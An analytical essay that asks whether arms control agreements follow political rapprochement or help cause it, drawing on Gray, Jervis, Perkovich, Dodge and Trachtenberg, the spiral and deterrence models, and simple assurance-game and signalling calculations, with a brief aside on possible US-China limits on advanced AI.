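# Does arms control follow political rapprochement or cause it?

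## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the term this meaning in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and most scholars still use it. A treaty that caps each side's long-range missiles is a typical case, but the term also covers bans on whole types of weapon, demilitarised zones, inspections and rules to stop a crisis from turning into a war by accident. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

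Scholars and officials have long disagreed about how arms control agreements relate to political relations between rivals. The strategist Colin Gray argued that states accept real limits only when they have little left to fight about, so a treaty is a result of good relations. Others hold that an agreement can itself reduce hostility, or that rivals can reach one while they are still hostile. A government with an armed rival takes a side, knowingly or not, when it decides whether its diplomats should work on the political dispute or on limiting weapons.

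### The terms

Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons, as when member states destroy their stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arms control overlaps with disarmament but is wider. Larsen and Wirtz (2009) explain in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* that, for the theorist Hedley Bull, it also covers restraint in the kinds of weapons that states develop and in how they use them. An arms control agreement can even increase the number of some weapons. Two rivals might agree to replace missiles in fixed silos, which tempt an attacker to strike first, with a larger number on submarines, which are hard to find. Schelling warned in *The Future of Arms Control* that the level of armament would not necessarily fall.

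Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, as when American inspectors count the missiles at a Russian base.

Détente is an easing of tension between rivals whose underlying conflict may remain. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union held summits and expanded trade while still arming opposite sides in other countries' wars. Rapprochement is a lasting reduction in the political conflict itself, as when rivals settle a dispute or one of them changes its aims. Britain and France achieved this in 1904 by settling their colonial quarrels over Egypt and Morocco.

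Much of the argument depends on the difference between détente, in which rivals reduce tensions, and rapprochement, in which they resolve their conflict. The claim that relations must improve before states can limit their arms may mean that rivals need rapprochement first, or only that they need détente. If rivals sign a serious treaty during a détente, with their conflict unresolved, that is strong evidence against the first version of the claim but no evidence against the second.

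### A dispute older than nuclear treaties

People were arguing about this before the First World War. In a 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion*, quoted in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, the English writer Norman Angell described a minority who hoped to end the arms race of the time through disarmament, or at least "a limitation of armament by agreement". He wrote that most people considered them dreamers.

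By the 1950s there were two settled opinions among people who cared about disarmament. Some thought it could only follow a general reduction of conflict between the superpowers, while others thought it would bring that reduction about. Jervis wrote in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) that the second group was larger, but according to Larsen and Wirtz, the prevailing assumption was that tensions had to relax first.

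Both accounts agree that thinking about arms control changed around 1960, when Schelling, Halperin, Bull and a few others argued that nuclear war would be so ruinous that even bitter enemies shared an interest in avoiding it, and could act on that interest without first settling their other disputes. The "fundamental postulate" of arms control, as Jervis calls it, is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. He notes that even in the Second World War the belligerents refrained from using poison gas, though he allows that one side or the other may have misjudged its own interests.

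In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* that helped to found the field, the political scientist William Fox distinguished complete disarmament from smaller measures. Complete disarmament, he wrote, would certainly not come before some easing of the disputes over divided Germany, Korea and Indochina. He was more hopeful about smaller measures. To the objection that nobody could trust the Russians, he replied that trust, if it ever came, would be "a consequence, and not a condition, of arms control". He required only that each party expect to gain more than it lost by joining and by staying in. In his view, political improvement had to come before complete disarmament but could follow from smaller measures, so the question may have no single answer.

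### Four causal claims

Some writers still strongly defend the claim that relations must improve first. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that states arm to pursue political goals, so a state with expansionist goals will not bargain away the weapons it needs to achieve them. It will instead use negotiations to restrict the rival programmes that worry it most. She argues that during the Cold War the arms control process "never had any innate power to improve political relations" between Washington and Moscow. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls the opposite belief "culturally egotistical" because those who hold it assume that opponents share American goals.

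The claim that arms control follows rapprochement rather than causing it combines two assertions, and one can be true without the other. The first is that relations must improve before states can reach an agreement, and the second is that an agreement does not improve relations. Jervis comes close to accepting only the second. He thinks enemies can cooperate on weapons, but that wars arise mostly from political conflicts that arms control cannot address. Evidence that treaties failed to improve relations therefore does not show that relations had to improve before the treaties were possible, though critics of arms control often infer one from the other.

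Those who believe that agreements improve relations have two different mechanisms in mind. The first is that weapons themselves cause hostility, so limiting them removes one of its causes. An essay in Dissent's *Arms and the Man* lists the idea that weapons are "a source, rather than a reflection, of tension" among the catchphrases of the new disarmament literature. The second mechanism is negotiation itself, which Larsen and Wirtz suggest may improve communication and reduce hostility. If so, a negotiation that ends without a treaty should help too, and the terms hardly matter. Dodge objects to this, arguing that once officials value the process for its own sake, they stop caring what is in the agreement.

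A third possibility is that arms control and rapprochement reinforce each other. Fox expected modest controls, if they worked, to build the confidence for more fundamental ones, and he thought a great power would test each step before taking the next. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, writing in the same issue of Daedalus, wanted one side to act first without a bargain, for example by stopping nuclear tests or evacuating a base, and expect the other side to reciprocate. Larger steps could follow once mutual suspicion had started to reverse. If the process works like this, it makes sense to ask which came first only about the opening round.

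Finally, a third factor may produce both the agreement and the better relations. The usual candidates are a new leader, economic strain and a new technology. Jervis attributed the arms control successes of the late 1980s to changes inside the Soviet Union. He argued that these changes altered the whole range of Soviet foreign policy, so obstacles that had been enormous under Leonid Brezhnev vanished under Mikhail Gorbachev.

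In Vaynman's less obvious version, political upheaval produces an agreement without any thaw. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, so it signs nothing. Then the rival's leadership changes, and the estimate falls towards 50 per cent. The government still doesn't trust its rival, but there is now a fair chance that a deal would hold. With intrusive inspections to guard against cheating, the government may find the gamble worth taking. Jervis points to a Soviet Union that really had changed, whereas Vaynman's argument requires only that outsiders are no longer confident they know the rival's intentions.

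### The strong thesis and the weak one

The claim that hostility obstructs arms control has a strong and a weak version. The strong thesis is that hostile states reach no meaningful agreements at all, and the weak thesis is that hostility makes agreements rarer, shallower and shorter-lived. Bauer states the strong thesis in her summary of the "hard realists", who hold that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) is closer to the weak thesis, treating the quality of political relations as affecting the negotiation, ratification and implementation of agreements.

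A single clear counterexample would refute the strong thesis, which is why its defenders rely heavily on the word "meaningful". Because the weak thesis can't be refuted by any single case, testing it requires comparing many pairs of states, both friendly and hostile, including pairs that never signed an arms control agreement.

Writers do not always make clear which thesis they hold. In his foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne writes that serious hostility frustrates arms control, which few would dispute, but a few lines later he endorses Gray's stronger view that arms control between hostile states "must fail". Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of his generation, held the strong thesis about disarmament but a much weaker one about narrow deals. In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson, he held that disarmament could become possible only when the two sides no longer feared each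 other. Yet he saw the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban as a sign that both sides were able and willing to reach "limited technical agreement".

### Timing, depth and survival

Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish the causal claims: whether the agreement came before or after relations improved, how much it restrained the parties, and what happened to it when relations worsened.

| If this is true | Timing | Depth | Survival when relations sour |
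|---|---|---|---|
| Relations must improve first | The thaw comes before the agreement | Real limits appear only after the thaw; earlier ones are token | The parties soon cheat or withdraw |
| Agreements improve relations | The agreement comes before the thaw | Real limits are possible amid hostility, and tighter ones should ease it more | Compliance continues for a time and slows the souring |
| Each feeds the other | Small agreements and small improvements alternate | Limits tighten step by step | A bad enough shock sends the sequence into reverse |
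| A third factor produces both | Both follow the same event, in either order | Depth varies with the strength of that factor | The agreement lasts while the factor lasts |

Timing may be the most misleading test, though it looks like the easiest. Historians often date a thaw from the summit where two leaders signed a treaty, which makes the two coincide by definition. A sound test needs signs of better relations that are unrelated to arms control, such as a border settlement, a troop withdrawal or a change in what leaders say about the rival in private. Even then, the order of events cannot show whether the treaty required better relations or a third factor, such as a new leader, produced both. A new leader can change the tone in one speech, but a treaty takes years to draft, so the thaw would come first even if it did nothing to cause the treaty.

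The depth of an arms control agreement is the difference between what a state does under it and what the state would have done without it. A ban on a weapon that neither side wanted has no depth. Because states tend to sign agreements to do what they already meant to do, a good record of compliance can be a selection effect, which makes it look as if the treaty changed their behaviour when it did not. To estimate depth, a historian has to find out what the generals were planning to buy before the negotiations, and that usually means waiting for the archives to open.

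The hardest test for an agreement, and so the most informative, is whether it survives when relations worsen. An agreement that only reflects good relations should not outlive them, while one that rests on an interest the rivals share even as enemies should hold at least for a while. But a treaty can survive on paper after one party has stopped obeying it. Payne complains that Washington sticks to the terms of agreements long after its opponents have abandoned them. Survival should therefore be measured by how long both sides comply, since formal withdrawal may come much later.

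### Why "successful" needs its own definition

None of these tests works if "success" is defined to include good relations. If an analyst calls an arms control agreement successful only when tension falls, every agreement between states that stay hostile counts as a failure, and Gray is right by definition. An enthusiast who takes each signing as proof of warmer relations makes the same mistake in reverse. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns that states often use negotiations to pursue a competitive advantage, so holding talks does not show that they have chosen to cooperate.

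Maurer also shows why it is hard to agree on a definition. Some people want arms control to shrink arsenals and weaken the interests that profit from them, others want it to remove weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and others want it to hold back a dangerous rival while their own side stays strong. They may therefore judge the same treaty quite differently. Supporters of disarmament praise the 1987 INF Treaty for eliminating an entire category of weapons, but it covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and bound only two countries.

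Schelling and Halperin's definition is a better standard because it does not include friendship. An agreement succeeds to the extent that it makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for than it would otherwise have been. The likelihood of a war that never happened is almost impossible to measure, so in practice the evidence has to be narrower: which weapons the parties gave up or did not build, how much they saved, what they could see of each other's forces, and how long these effects lasted. By this standard, an agreement can succeed between states that remain hostile throughout. It can also succeed even if the parties go to war over a territorial dispute that it did not cover.

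The same questions now arise over advanced AI, where the states with the most to agree on, the United States and China, are rivals. If relations must improve first, negotiators who seek limits on AI today are wasting their effort, and it would be better to work on disputes such as the one over Taiwan. If agreements can come before better relations, waiting for relations to improve could use up the years when limits would do the most good. If agreements and better relations reinforce each other, it makes sense to start with a small agreement that both sides can verify. And if new leaders or sudden shocks create the opportunities for agreement, the priority is to have a workable draft ready when one arises.

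## Why did Gray think arms control fails when it is needed?

Colin Gray, who advised the American government on nuclear strategy, argued that arms control cannot work between the states that need it. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that the more inclined states are to fight each other, the less they will accept meaningful limits on their weapons, so arms control is available only when it is little needed. He called this the arms control paradox. It builds on the older idea that armaments are a symptom of political quarrels, a view Gray had expressed in the title of his winter 1972–73 article, *The Arms Race Is About Politics*.

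Amy Nelson uses the same phrase for a different problem. She argues that uncertainty, especially about new technology, makes agreements both more necessary and harder to reach. Gray thought the obstacle was hostility between parties that usually understood each other's ambitions all too well, or should have.

### The argument, step by step

Put in order, Gray's argument runs as follows.

1. States acquire weapons to serve political aims.
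2. Two states with opposed aims each want a military advantage over the other.
3. Each will therefore refuse any limit that would cost it an advantage, or will sign the limit and evade it.
4. So the limits that both sides accept and keep will not restrain either of them much.

Gray stated his starting point most plainly in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), where he wrote that the main problem for international security was not weapons but "the motives of communities to acquire and use them". In 455 the Roman emperor Marcian banned the sale of weapons to the barbarians. Gray supposed that the ban inconvenienced the Huns, and he thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the same kind of inconvenience.

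Gray's fullest account of the Soviet-American rivalry is a 1982 essay, reprinted in the posthumous collection *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026). He argued that political antagonism, part geopolitical and part ideological, drove the arms race "at root". He thought American arms controllers were wrong to treat the race as a system they could regulate with hardly any reference to politics. Soviet leaders, in his view, did not make this mistake, because a military lead gave them more political freedom of action. Gray judged the military balance by how much freedom of action each side would have, and he thought the United States should want a lead too. In a 1984 essay that Dodge quotes, he denied that it had any interest in "a tolerably even balance of forces" with the Soviet Union.

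In 1982, Gray supported this conclusion with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow had negotiated over long-range nuclear weapons since 1969. He wrote that the resulting agreements "simply have recorded the extant strategic nuclear balance", and argued that the talks had failed because they rested on "far too narrow a base of common interests". He expected the arms race to continue until the Soviet Union had a revolution or the two sides fought. In *Weapons Don't Make War* (1993), which Dodge also quotes, he wrote that the antagonism that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail".

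Gray took a position close to the weak thesis in 1983, when he criticised a draft letter on nuclear weapons by America's Catholic bishops. He accepted that arms control could be of "modest assistance to strategic stability", but no more than that. By 1992 he was defending the strong thesis.

### Do weapons always serve political aims?

Gray's own research gives some reason to doubt his argument. In *The Urge to Compete*, Gray (1974) warned that states race for many reasons and that different groups within a state have different ones. He observed that the Soviet Union gave the Pentagon's agencies a general justification for "the real contest", which was with the other armed services and the budget office.

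Gray's 1982 essay gives the example of President Jimmy Carter's plan to hide 200 of the new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. Gray wrote that the figure of 200 came from the Air Force's negotiations with a senator who objected to a force big enough to look like a first-strike weapon, not from the Soviet threat. He also described a Soviet arms industry that ran on five-year plans and kept its design bureaus and factories busy whatever the United States did.

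If that is right, part of every arsenal serves no foreign policy aim, and a government could trade that part away without giving up anything it wants from its rival. Gray could reply that these weapons are the least worth limiting, and that the military services and manufacturers would strongly resist giving them up. But then the obstacle would no longer be the quarrel between the two states.

Miller (1984) made that obstacle his main explanation in *Politics over Promise*, concluding that domestic politics had held back arms control at least as much as anything else. President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but in 1963 he settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban, and he did not think the Senate, where 34 members can block a treaty, would approve one without their support. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger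 did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because the military seemed to want too much in return for supporting it. A new administration usually loses about a year reviewing its predecessor's policy, and election years are often bad too, so Miller estimated that as many as two years in every four could be poor for negotiation.

Gray could answer that this resistance still comes from hostility between rivals, since generals and senators resist treaties because they fear the other side. Miller partly agrees. He thought that linkage, meaning that progress on arms control depends on the other side's conduct elsewhere, was unavoidable whether or not a president chose it as a policy, because voters react to what they see on the news. He says the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 helped kill the SALT II treaty. But fear of Moscow can't fully explain when treaties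 stall. In 1976 President Gerald Ford put a nearly finished SALT II on hold because Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, a decision Ford later regretted. Soviet aims were much the same before and after the primaries. Domestic politics therefore does more to explain when opponents of a treaty win, even if hostility may explain why treaties always have opponents.

### Do opposed aims rule out shared interests?

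Gray's most doubtful inference is that states with opposed aims will seek advantage in everything. Enemies may disagree about who should dominate Europe and still both want to avoid an accidental war. Gray accepted such common interests more than his conclusion suggests. In 1982 he described Soviet leaders as preparing to win a war with the United States while hoping to avoid one. A year later he wrote that in a third world war both sides would have "the strongest imaginable motives" to be restrained in choosing targets.

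If enemies have reasons for restraint during a war, they also have reasons in peacetime to agree on measures that keep a crisis from escalating. Gray could reply that such restraint needs no treaty. That is fair where each side can hold back by itself, as in choosing targets, but a hotline requires both sides to take part.

Rivals also share an interest in avoiding wasted spending. Suppose each of two rivals plans to build 500 more missiles. If both do so, the balance between them stays roughly the same and both are poorer. A cap would restrain both a good deal without putting either at a disadvantage. *No Losers* (Perkovich, 2024) quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Lyndon Johnson made a similar case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson warned that if both sides built missile defences and then more missiles to overcome them, they would incur "colossal costs"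 and be no safer.

The United States entered SALT believing that both governments wanted to spend less on defence and agree on a plateau. Gray held that this was true of the United States but not true enough of the Soviet Union to guide policy, because a government that believes more weapons always bring more influence does not see another 500 missiles as waste.

Gray may have been right about Leonid Brezhnev's government. But then the paradox depends on what one government believed, and another hostile government might believe something else. Such beliefs are also hard to establish. Gray acknowledged a "near-total absence of direct evidence" about the motives behind particular Soviet weapons, and said that he and the scholars he was criticising mostly had to infer those motives from the hardware.

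John Maurer's account of competitive negotiation suggests that rivals who are both looking for an advantage can still strike a bargain, because they may value the same weapons differently. Gray's own description of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited defences against long-range missiles, provides an example. According to Gray, the treaty suited Moscow because it closed off a technological contest in which the Soviet Union was almost a decade behind. Soviet planners were probably far from sure that their missiles could get through Safeguard, the American defensive system that the treaty in effect ended. Two hostile states had therefore agreed to a limit that stopped a real weapon, which the Soviet Union took seriously.

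Gray's followers regard the treaty as a bad bargain. Trachtenberg points out that the greatest growth in Soviet missiles able to destroy protected military targets came after it was signed, when American officials had expected the opposite. They may be right, but an agreement between hostile states that harms the more trusting party still has an effect. A senator deciding how to vote may not care whether a treaty is harmful or merely ineffective, but the distinction matters a great deal to anyone asking whether rapprochement has to come first, because even a lopsided treaty shows that states can reach an agreement while they are still enemies.

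### What would count as a counterexample?

A defender of Gray can use the word "meaningful" to protect his claim from any evidence. If hostile states sign a treaty and both comply, the defender can say that the limits were not meaningful or that the states were no longer really hostile. Dodge credits the INF Treaty to the change in political relations under Mikhail Gorbachev. She may well be right, but showing this requires evidence other than the treaty itself that relations had changed.

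We can avoid this problem by defining "meaningful" before looking at the outcome. A limit could count as meaningful if it stopped a programme that a government had already begun to fund or had firmly planned. A defender of Gray should be able to accept this definition, because it is close to Dodge's wording, which refers to capabilities that a state finds useful for its priority interests. By this standard, the ABM Treaty was meaningful, at least on the American side.

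Many other agreements are consistent with Gray's view. Miller noted that several treaties signed from 1959 onwards kept weapons out of places that had none, such as Antarctica, the seabed and outer space. The ban on biological weapons covered something nobody had much incentive to use. During the decade of SALT, from 1971 to 1980, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. Miller supported arms control, so this is a substantial concession, and it suggests that Gray's generalisation fits much of the record even though it does not always hold.

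Modest agreements are still defensible, as Matthew Bunn argued in his 1990 article *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*. Miller thought that even the limited restraints of his time were considerably better than none, given what unrestrained competition might lead to. A ban on a weapon that nobody has yet deployed changes little at first, but it may matter later, because it is easier to keep weapons off the seabed than to remove them once two navies depend on them. Gray, however, warned in 1983 that inflated hopes for arms control do real damage, because the disillusionment that follows is just as inflated. That is a good reason for governments to promise less, but hardly a reason to refuse a useful treaty that requires little of them.

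### Cheating and looking away

Proponents of the paradox usually also claim that democracies keep their agreements while authoritarian opponents cheat, and that democratic governments overlook the cheating to protect the negotiations.

Dodge explains how both could happen. Once the Senate approves a treaty, it becomes American law, and the armed services stop spending money on weapons they will not be allowed to build. Congress is reluctant to fund even research that the treaty permits. The United States has observed the terms of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty even though the Senate rejected it. In Dodge's view, the country has lost much of its skill in making warheads, while Russia and China did not hold themselves to the same restraint. Presidents keep quiet about violations because none wants to tell voters that they are less safe than when he took office, especially if a treaty he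 presented as a triumph is the reason. Officials who raise the alarm risk being called enemies of peace.

The charge of cheating is in some tension with the paradox. A government has no reason to cheat on a limit that doesn't restrict what it wants to do. If hostile states often cheat, they must often sign limits that would restrain them if they complied. Whether those limits work then depends on how quickly the other side can detect a violation and what it will do about it.

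The record of compliance is also less one-sided than Dodge's account implies. Perkovich agrees that Russia broke the INF Treaty by deploying a prohibited missile and has used banned chemical weapons in assassinations. But he notes that the Soviet Union corrected an earlier violation, a radar built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty. He says the United States tends to withdraw from agreements, as it did from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later from the nuclear deal with Iran, although the other side was complying in both cases. He suggests that states without a free press or opposition parties may find secret cheating less risky than democracies do. Cheating can also be a sign that the military balance has shifted against one party since the signing, in which case adjusting the terms might save the agreement. Gray would probably have taken this as support for his view, since it means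 that treaties last only as long as the interests behind them.

Democratic governments do not always ignore violations. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing the SALT limits because of Soviet violations, and Donald Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty after years of Russian violations. Dodge describes both decisions herself, so her complaint is that governments respond too slowly. She also proposes that a "red team" of sceptics advise every American negotiation, that Congress require the government to set out penalties for violations in advance, and that presidents make less fuss about signing ceremonies. These remedies would be pointless if arms control between hostile states were bound to fail. Dodge says the country would be better off without arms control if it does not make such corrections, which implies that an agreement might sometimes be worth having if it does.

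### Two opponents instead of one

Gray developed his argument with the Soviet Union in mind. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, applies it to Russia and China. He points out that the United States does not need an arms control treaty with Britain or France. He thinks neither Russia nor China will accept meaningful limits on its forces, because both are building up their forces to displace the United States as the leading power.

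Trachtenberg mainly criticizes Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in 2026. She has proposed parallel talks with Russia, to preserve those limits, and with China, to make its forces more predictable. Trachtenberg objects that "stability" in such proposals means preserving an international order that Russia and China want to replace. He thinks the United States can talk to them but should not negotiate, because in his experience Washington delays or cancels the weapons under discussion during negotiations. Dodge adds that New START obliged the United States to make most of the reductions and allowed Russia to build up to the ceilings. The National Institute for Public Policy, which Gray co-founded, published both studies, so their agreement with Gray shows that his school is still active but should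 not count as independent confirmation.

Trachtenberg moves rather quickly from China's wish for a different world order to its reasons for building missiles. Perkovich thinks one of those reasons is to ensure that enough missiles would survive an American first strike. Beijing could have both motives at once. The silos look the same in satellite images under either motive, but the difference matters because a state that fears for its ability to retaliate might trade some of its missiles for limits on American missile defences, whereas a state seeking superiority would not.

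Perkovich would find out by making an offer. Washington could propose talks on limiting defensive interceptors in exchange for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, and learn from the response. Such a test could cause the delay that Trachtenberg worries about, but a government can keep its weapons programmes going while it talks. Perkovich notes that governments commonly use the threat of new weapons to get a reluctant rival to bargain.

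Perkovich's broader reply to Gray is that arms restraint and political relations work "synergistically", each helping the other. He does not claim this is easy, and some of his evidence supports Gray. The American and Soviet stockpiles once held about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each. The only deep cuts, he writes, came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. He also quotes the China specialist Tong Zhao, who doubts that Washington and Beijing can reach nuclear stability without a serious effort to address their political tensions.

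The two men hold similar views on large reductions. They disagree about whether small acts of restraint can start to change a hostile relationship, or whether the hostility is fixed before negotiations begin. In 1982 Gray thought it was fixed because the Soviet state needed a foreign enemy to justify its rule and could never become just another authoritarian power. Within a decade, Soviet leaders had given up the struggle with the West without a war. Gray could say that this took the revolution he had called for. If so, the Soviet leadership began that revolution itself, while negotiating with the enemy Gray thought it needed.

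## When could limiting arms reduce hostility?

Whether Gray or Perkovich is right depends largely on why a relationship is hostile. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two explanations. In the spiral model, states that want only security frighten each other by arming, and the fear grows into hostility. In the deterrence model, hostility comes from a state with expansionist aims, which other states encourage when they show restraint. Limiting arms therefore removes a cause of hostility if the spiral model fits, but if the deterrence model fits, it leaves the cause in place and may make matters worse.

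### Two readings of the same build-up

The spiral model rests on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis contrasts this with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy able to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so Germans had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

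Fear becomes hostility when leaders do not see how threatening they look to a rival. They know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack, since they believe it has nothing to fear from them. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO could only be evidence of guilt.

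The deterrence model, as Glaser (1992) describes it in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, assumes that the rival is highly expansionist and shares few interests with the defending state. It also assumes that the rival knows the defender does not want to expand, takes concessions as weakness, and expects a government that gives way on one issue to give way on others. Glaser warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which makes none of these assumptions.

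Suppose a rival builds 200 new missiles. An official who believes the spiral model will think the rival is afraid, perhaps of something his own side built, and that matching the missiles will frighten it further, so he will want to offer mutual limits. A colleague who believes the deterrence model will think the rival wants the missiles for leverage and that offering limits would teach it that threats work, so she will want to build missiles in response.

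Advocates of the spiral model and advocates of the deterrence model each recommend the policy that the other side thinks causes wars. A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, explains that both models trace war to a policy that backfires. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival in the hope of improving the rival's behaviour, but the behaviour gets worse. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions in the same hope, with the same result. The rival then mistakenly ignores later warnings because it has seen the state back down before.

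The usual examples are the two world wars. Jervis wrote in his 1991 essay that threats and insecurity may have led to war in 1914, but British conciliation produced war 25 years later. He added in a note that neither case closely matches the model it illustrates. The British had tried to learn from 1914, and partly because of their views about how that war began, they were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. They followed a policy that might have worked well with a frightened Germany.

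### Does the dispute about motives settle the dispute about arms control?

Beliefs about an adversary's aims settle much of the disagreement over whether limiting arms can reduce hostility. Gray's paradox comes from applying the deterrence model to treaties, and the hope that agreements will improve relations usually comes from applying the spiral model. Two people who agree about what Moscow or Beijing wants will seldom disagree for long about what a treaty could do.

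Even with a highly aggressive rival, limits on vulnerable weapons could make an accidental war less likely without changing the hostility. But Jervis did not think that fear of a first strike had caused many wars, and he found it hard to name even one war in which both sides would have preferred to return immediately to peace on the old terms.

A treaty may also fail to help two states that want only security. If each feels safe only with the larger army, no ratio will satisfy both. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma and thinks conciliating a state in this position can be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor.

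### The arithmetic of restraint

A simple game shows more exactly when fear alone can prevent restraint. Two rivals must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or build a new weapon. Both would most like joint restraint, but each prefers to arm if it expects the other to. This is an assurance game, which Jervis calls by its older name, the stag hunt. That name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but may each chase a rabbit for fear that someone else will. The game could describe a contest over battleships or advanced AI.

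The numbers below are illustrative and show what each outcome is worth to one of the two states.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So holding back is worthwhile only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be at least 2/3. If each state thinks there is an even chance that the other will arm, both will arm, although both would have preferred that neither did.

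Now suppose the state could detect the rival's new weapons early enough to start its own programme before falling far behind. Holding back while the rival arms is still a bad outcome, but it is worth 1.5 instead of 0. On average, holding back is now worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The state can reasonably hold back even if it thinks the rival is twice as likely to arm as not. Neither side has become friendlier or more trusting, which supports Fox's remark that trust need not come before arms control.

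Jervis makes the same point without numbers. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to act on its worst suspicions, because it can wait and see what the rival does. Dividing a large bargain into small steps has a similar effect, since neither side risks much at any one step. But officials may disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind. When the United States debated rushing to develop the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

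Officials may also overlook the best outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, or if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

If a state can gain enough by arming alone, it will arm whatever it expects its rival to do. Suppose it could use its lead to force concessions from the rival, raising the 3 in the table to 5. Arming is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the value of holding back for every *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would arm, because 5 is more than 4. Raising the 0 to 1.5 would not change its choice, because it is not arming out of fear of being cheated.

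Detection can still help here, but only by cutting the gain from arming alone. If the rival would notice in time to respond, the lead might never become large enough to use. Suppose that early detection works for both sides, so that holding back against an arming rival is worth 1.5 and the gain from arming alone falls from 5 to 3.5. The state will then hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the gain stays above 4, the state will arm however likely it thinks the rival is to hold back.

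These calculations treat the choice as a single event, but rivals face it year after year. Even a state tempted by the 5 may hold back if cheating today would end an arrangement that benefits it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that might leave each other's spy satellites alone for fear of losing their own. But he argues that a long future also gives states a reason to bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer.

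Fearon has a more basic objection to games like this one. Scholars find it so hard to choose the payoffs that the exercise can seem pointless, and the table leaves out the bargaining over what "hold back" will mean. There are many ways to write an arms treaty, and each side will prefer a different one. Talks can therefore collapse even when both states would rather have a treaty than none, so a collapse is poor evidence that either wanted to expand.

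### Concessions that an expansionist would not make

A state that wants only security has good reason to convince its rival of this. Promises are not enough, since an expansionist state would make the same ones. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in formal models published in 2000 and 2005 that a concession is informative only if an expansionist state would be unwilling, or much less willing, to make it. Such a concession is called a costly signal, and Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s are a standard example.

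Suppose a government thinks there is one chance in three that its rival wants only security, and then the rival scraps some missiles. If an expansionist state would have been just as likely to scrap them, the estimate should not change. If a security-seeking state would scrap them 90 per cent of the time and an expansionist one 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 60 per cent. If the expansionist state would do so only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 82 per cent. Assuming a security-seeking rival would go on to hold back, only the last case takes the government past the two-thirds threshold in the first version of the game.

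An agreement with no depth should therefore reassure nobody, since it costs an expansionist state nothing.

A concession can also be too large to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe an objection from offensive realists, who hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. These realists argue that an expansionist state will make a small concession to lull its opponent, while a security-seeking state will not dare to make a large one, so no concession is both safe enough to offer and large enough to be convincing. Kydd replies that both kinds of state lose equally if the other side exploits their restraint, but only the expansionist gives up a chance to exploit the other side. The security-seeking state will therefore always accept somewhat more risk, so there is some concession that it would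 make and an expansionist would not. The deeper the distrust, the smaller that first concession has to be.

Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer paired them at random and made each player either "benign", with the preferences of the assurance game, or "hostile", with a reason to exploit a trusting partner. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign. They made one choice for stakes that varied from game to game, saw what their partner did, and then made a second choice for fixed stakes.

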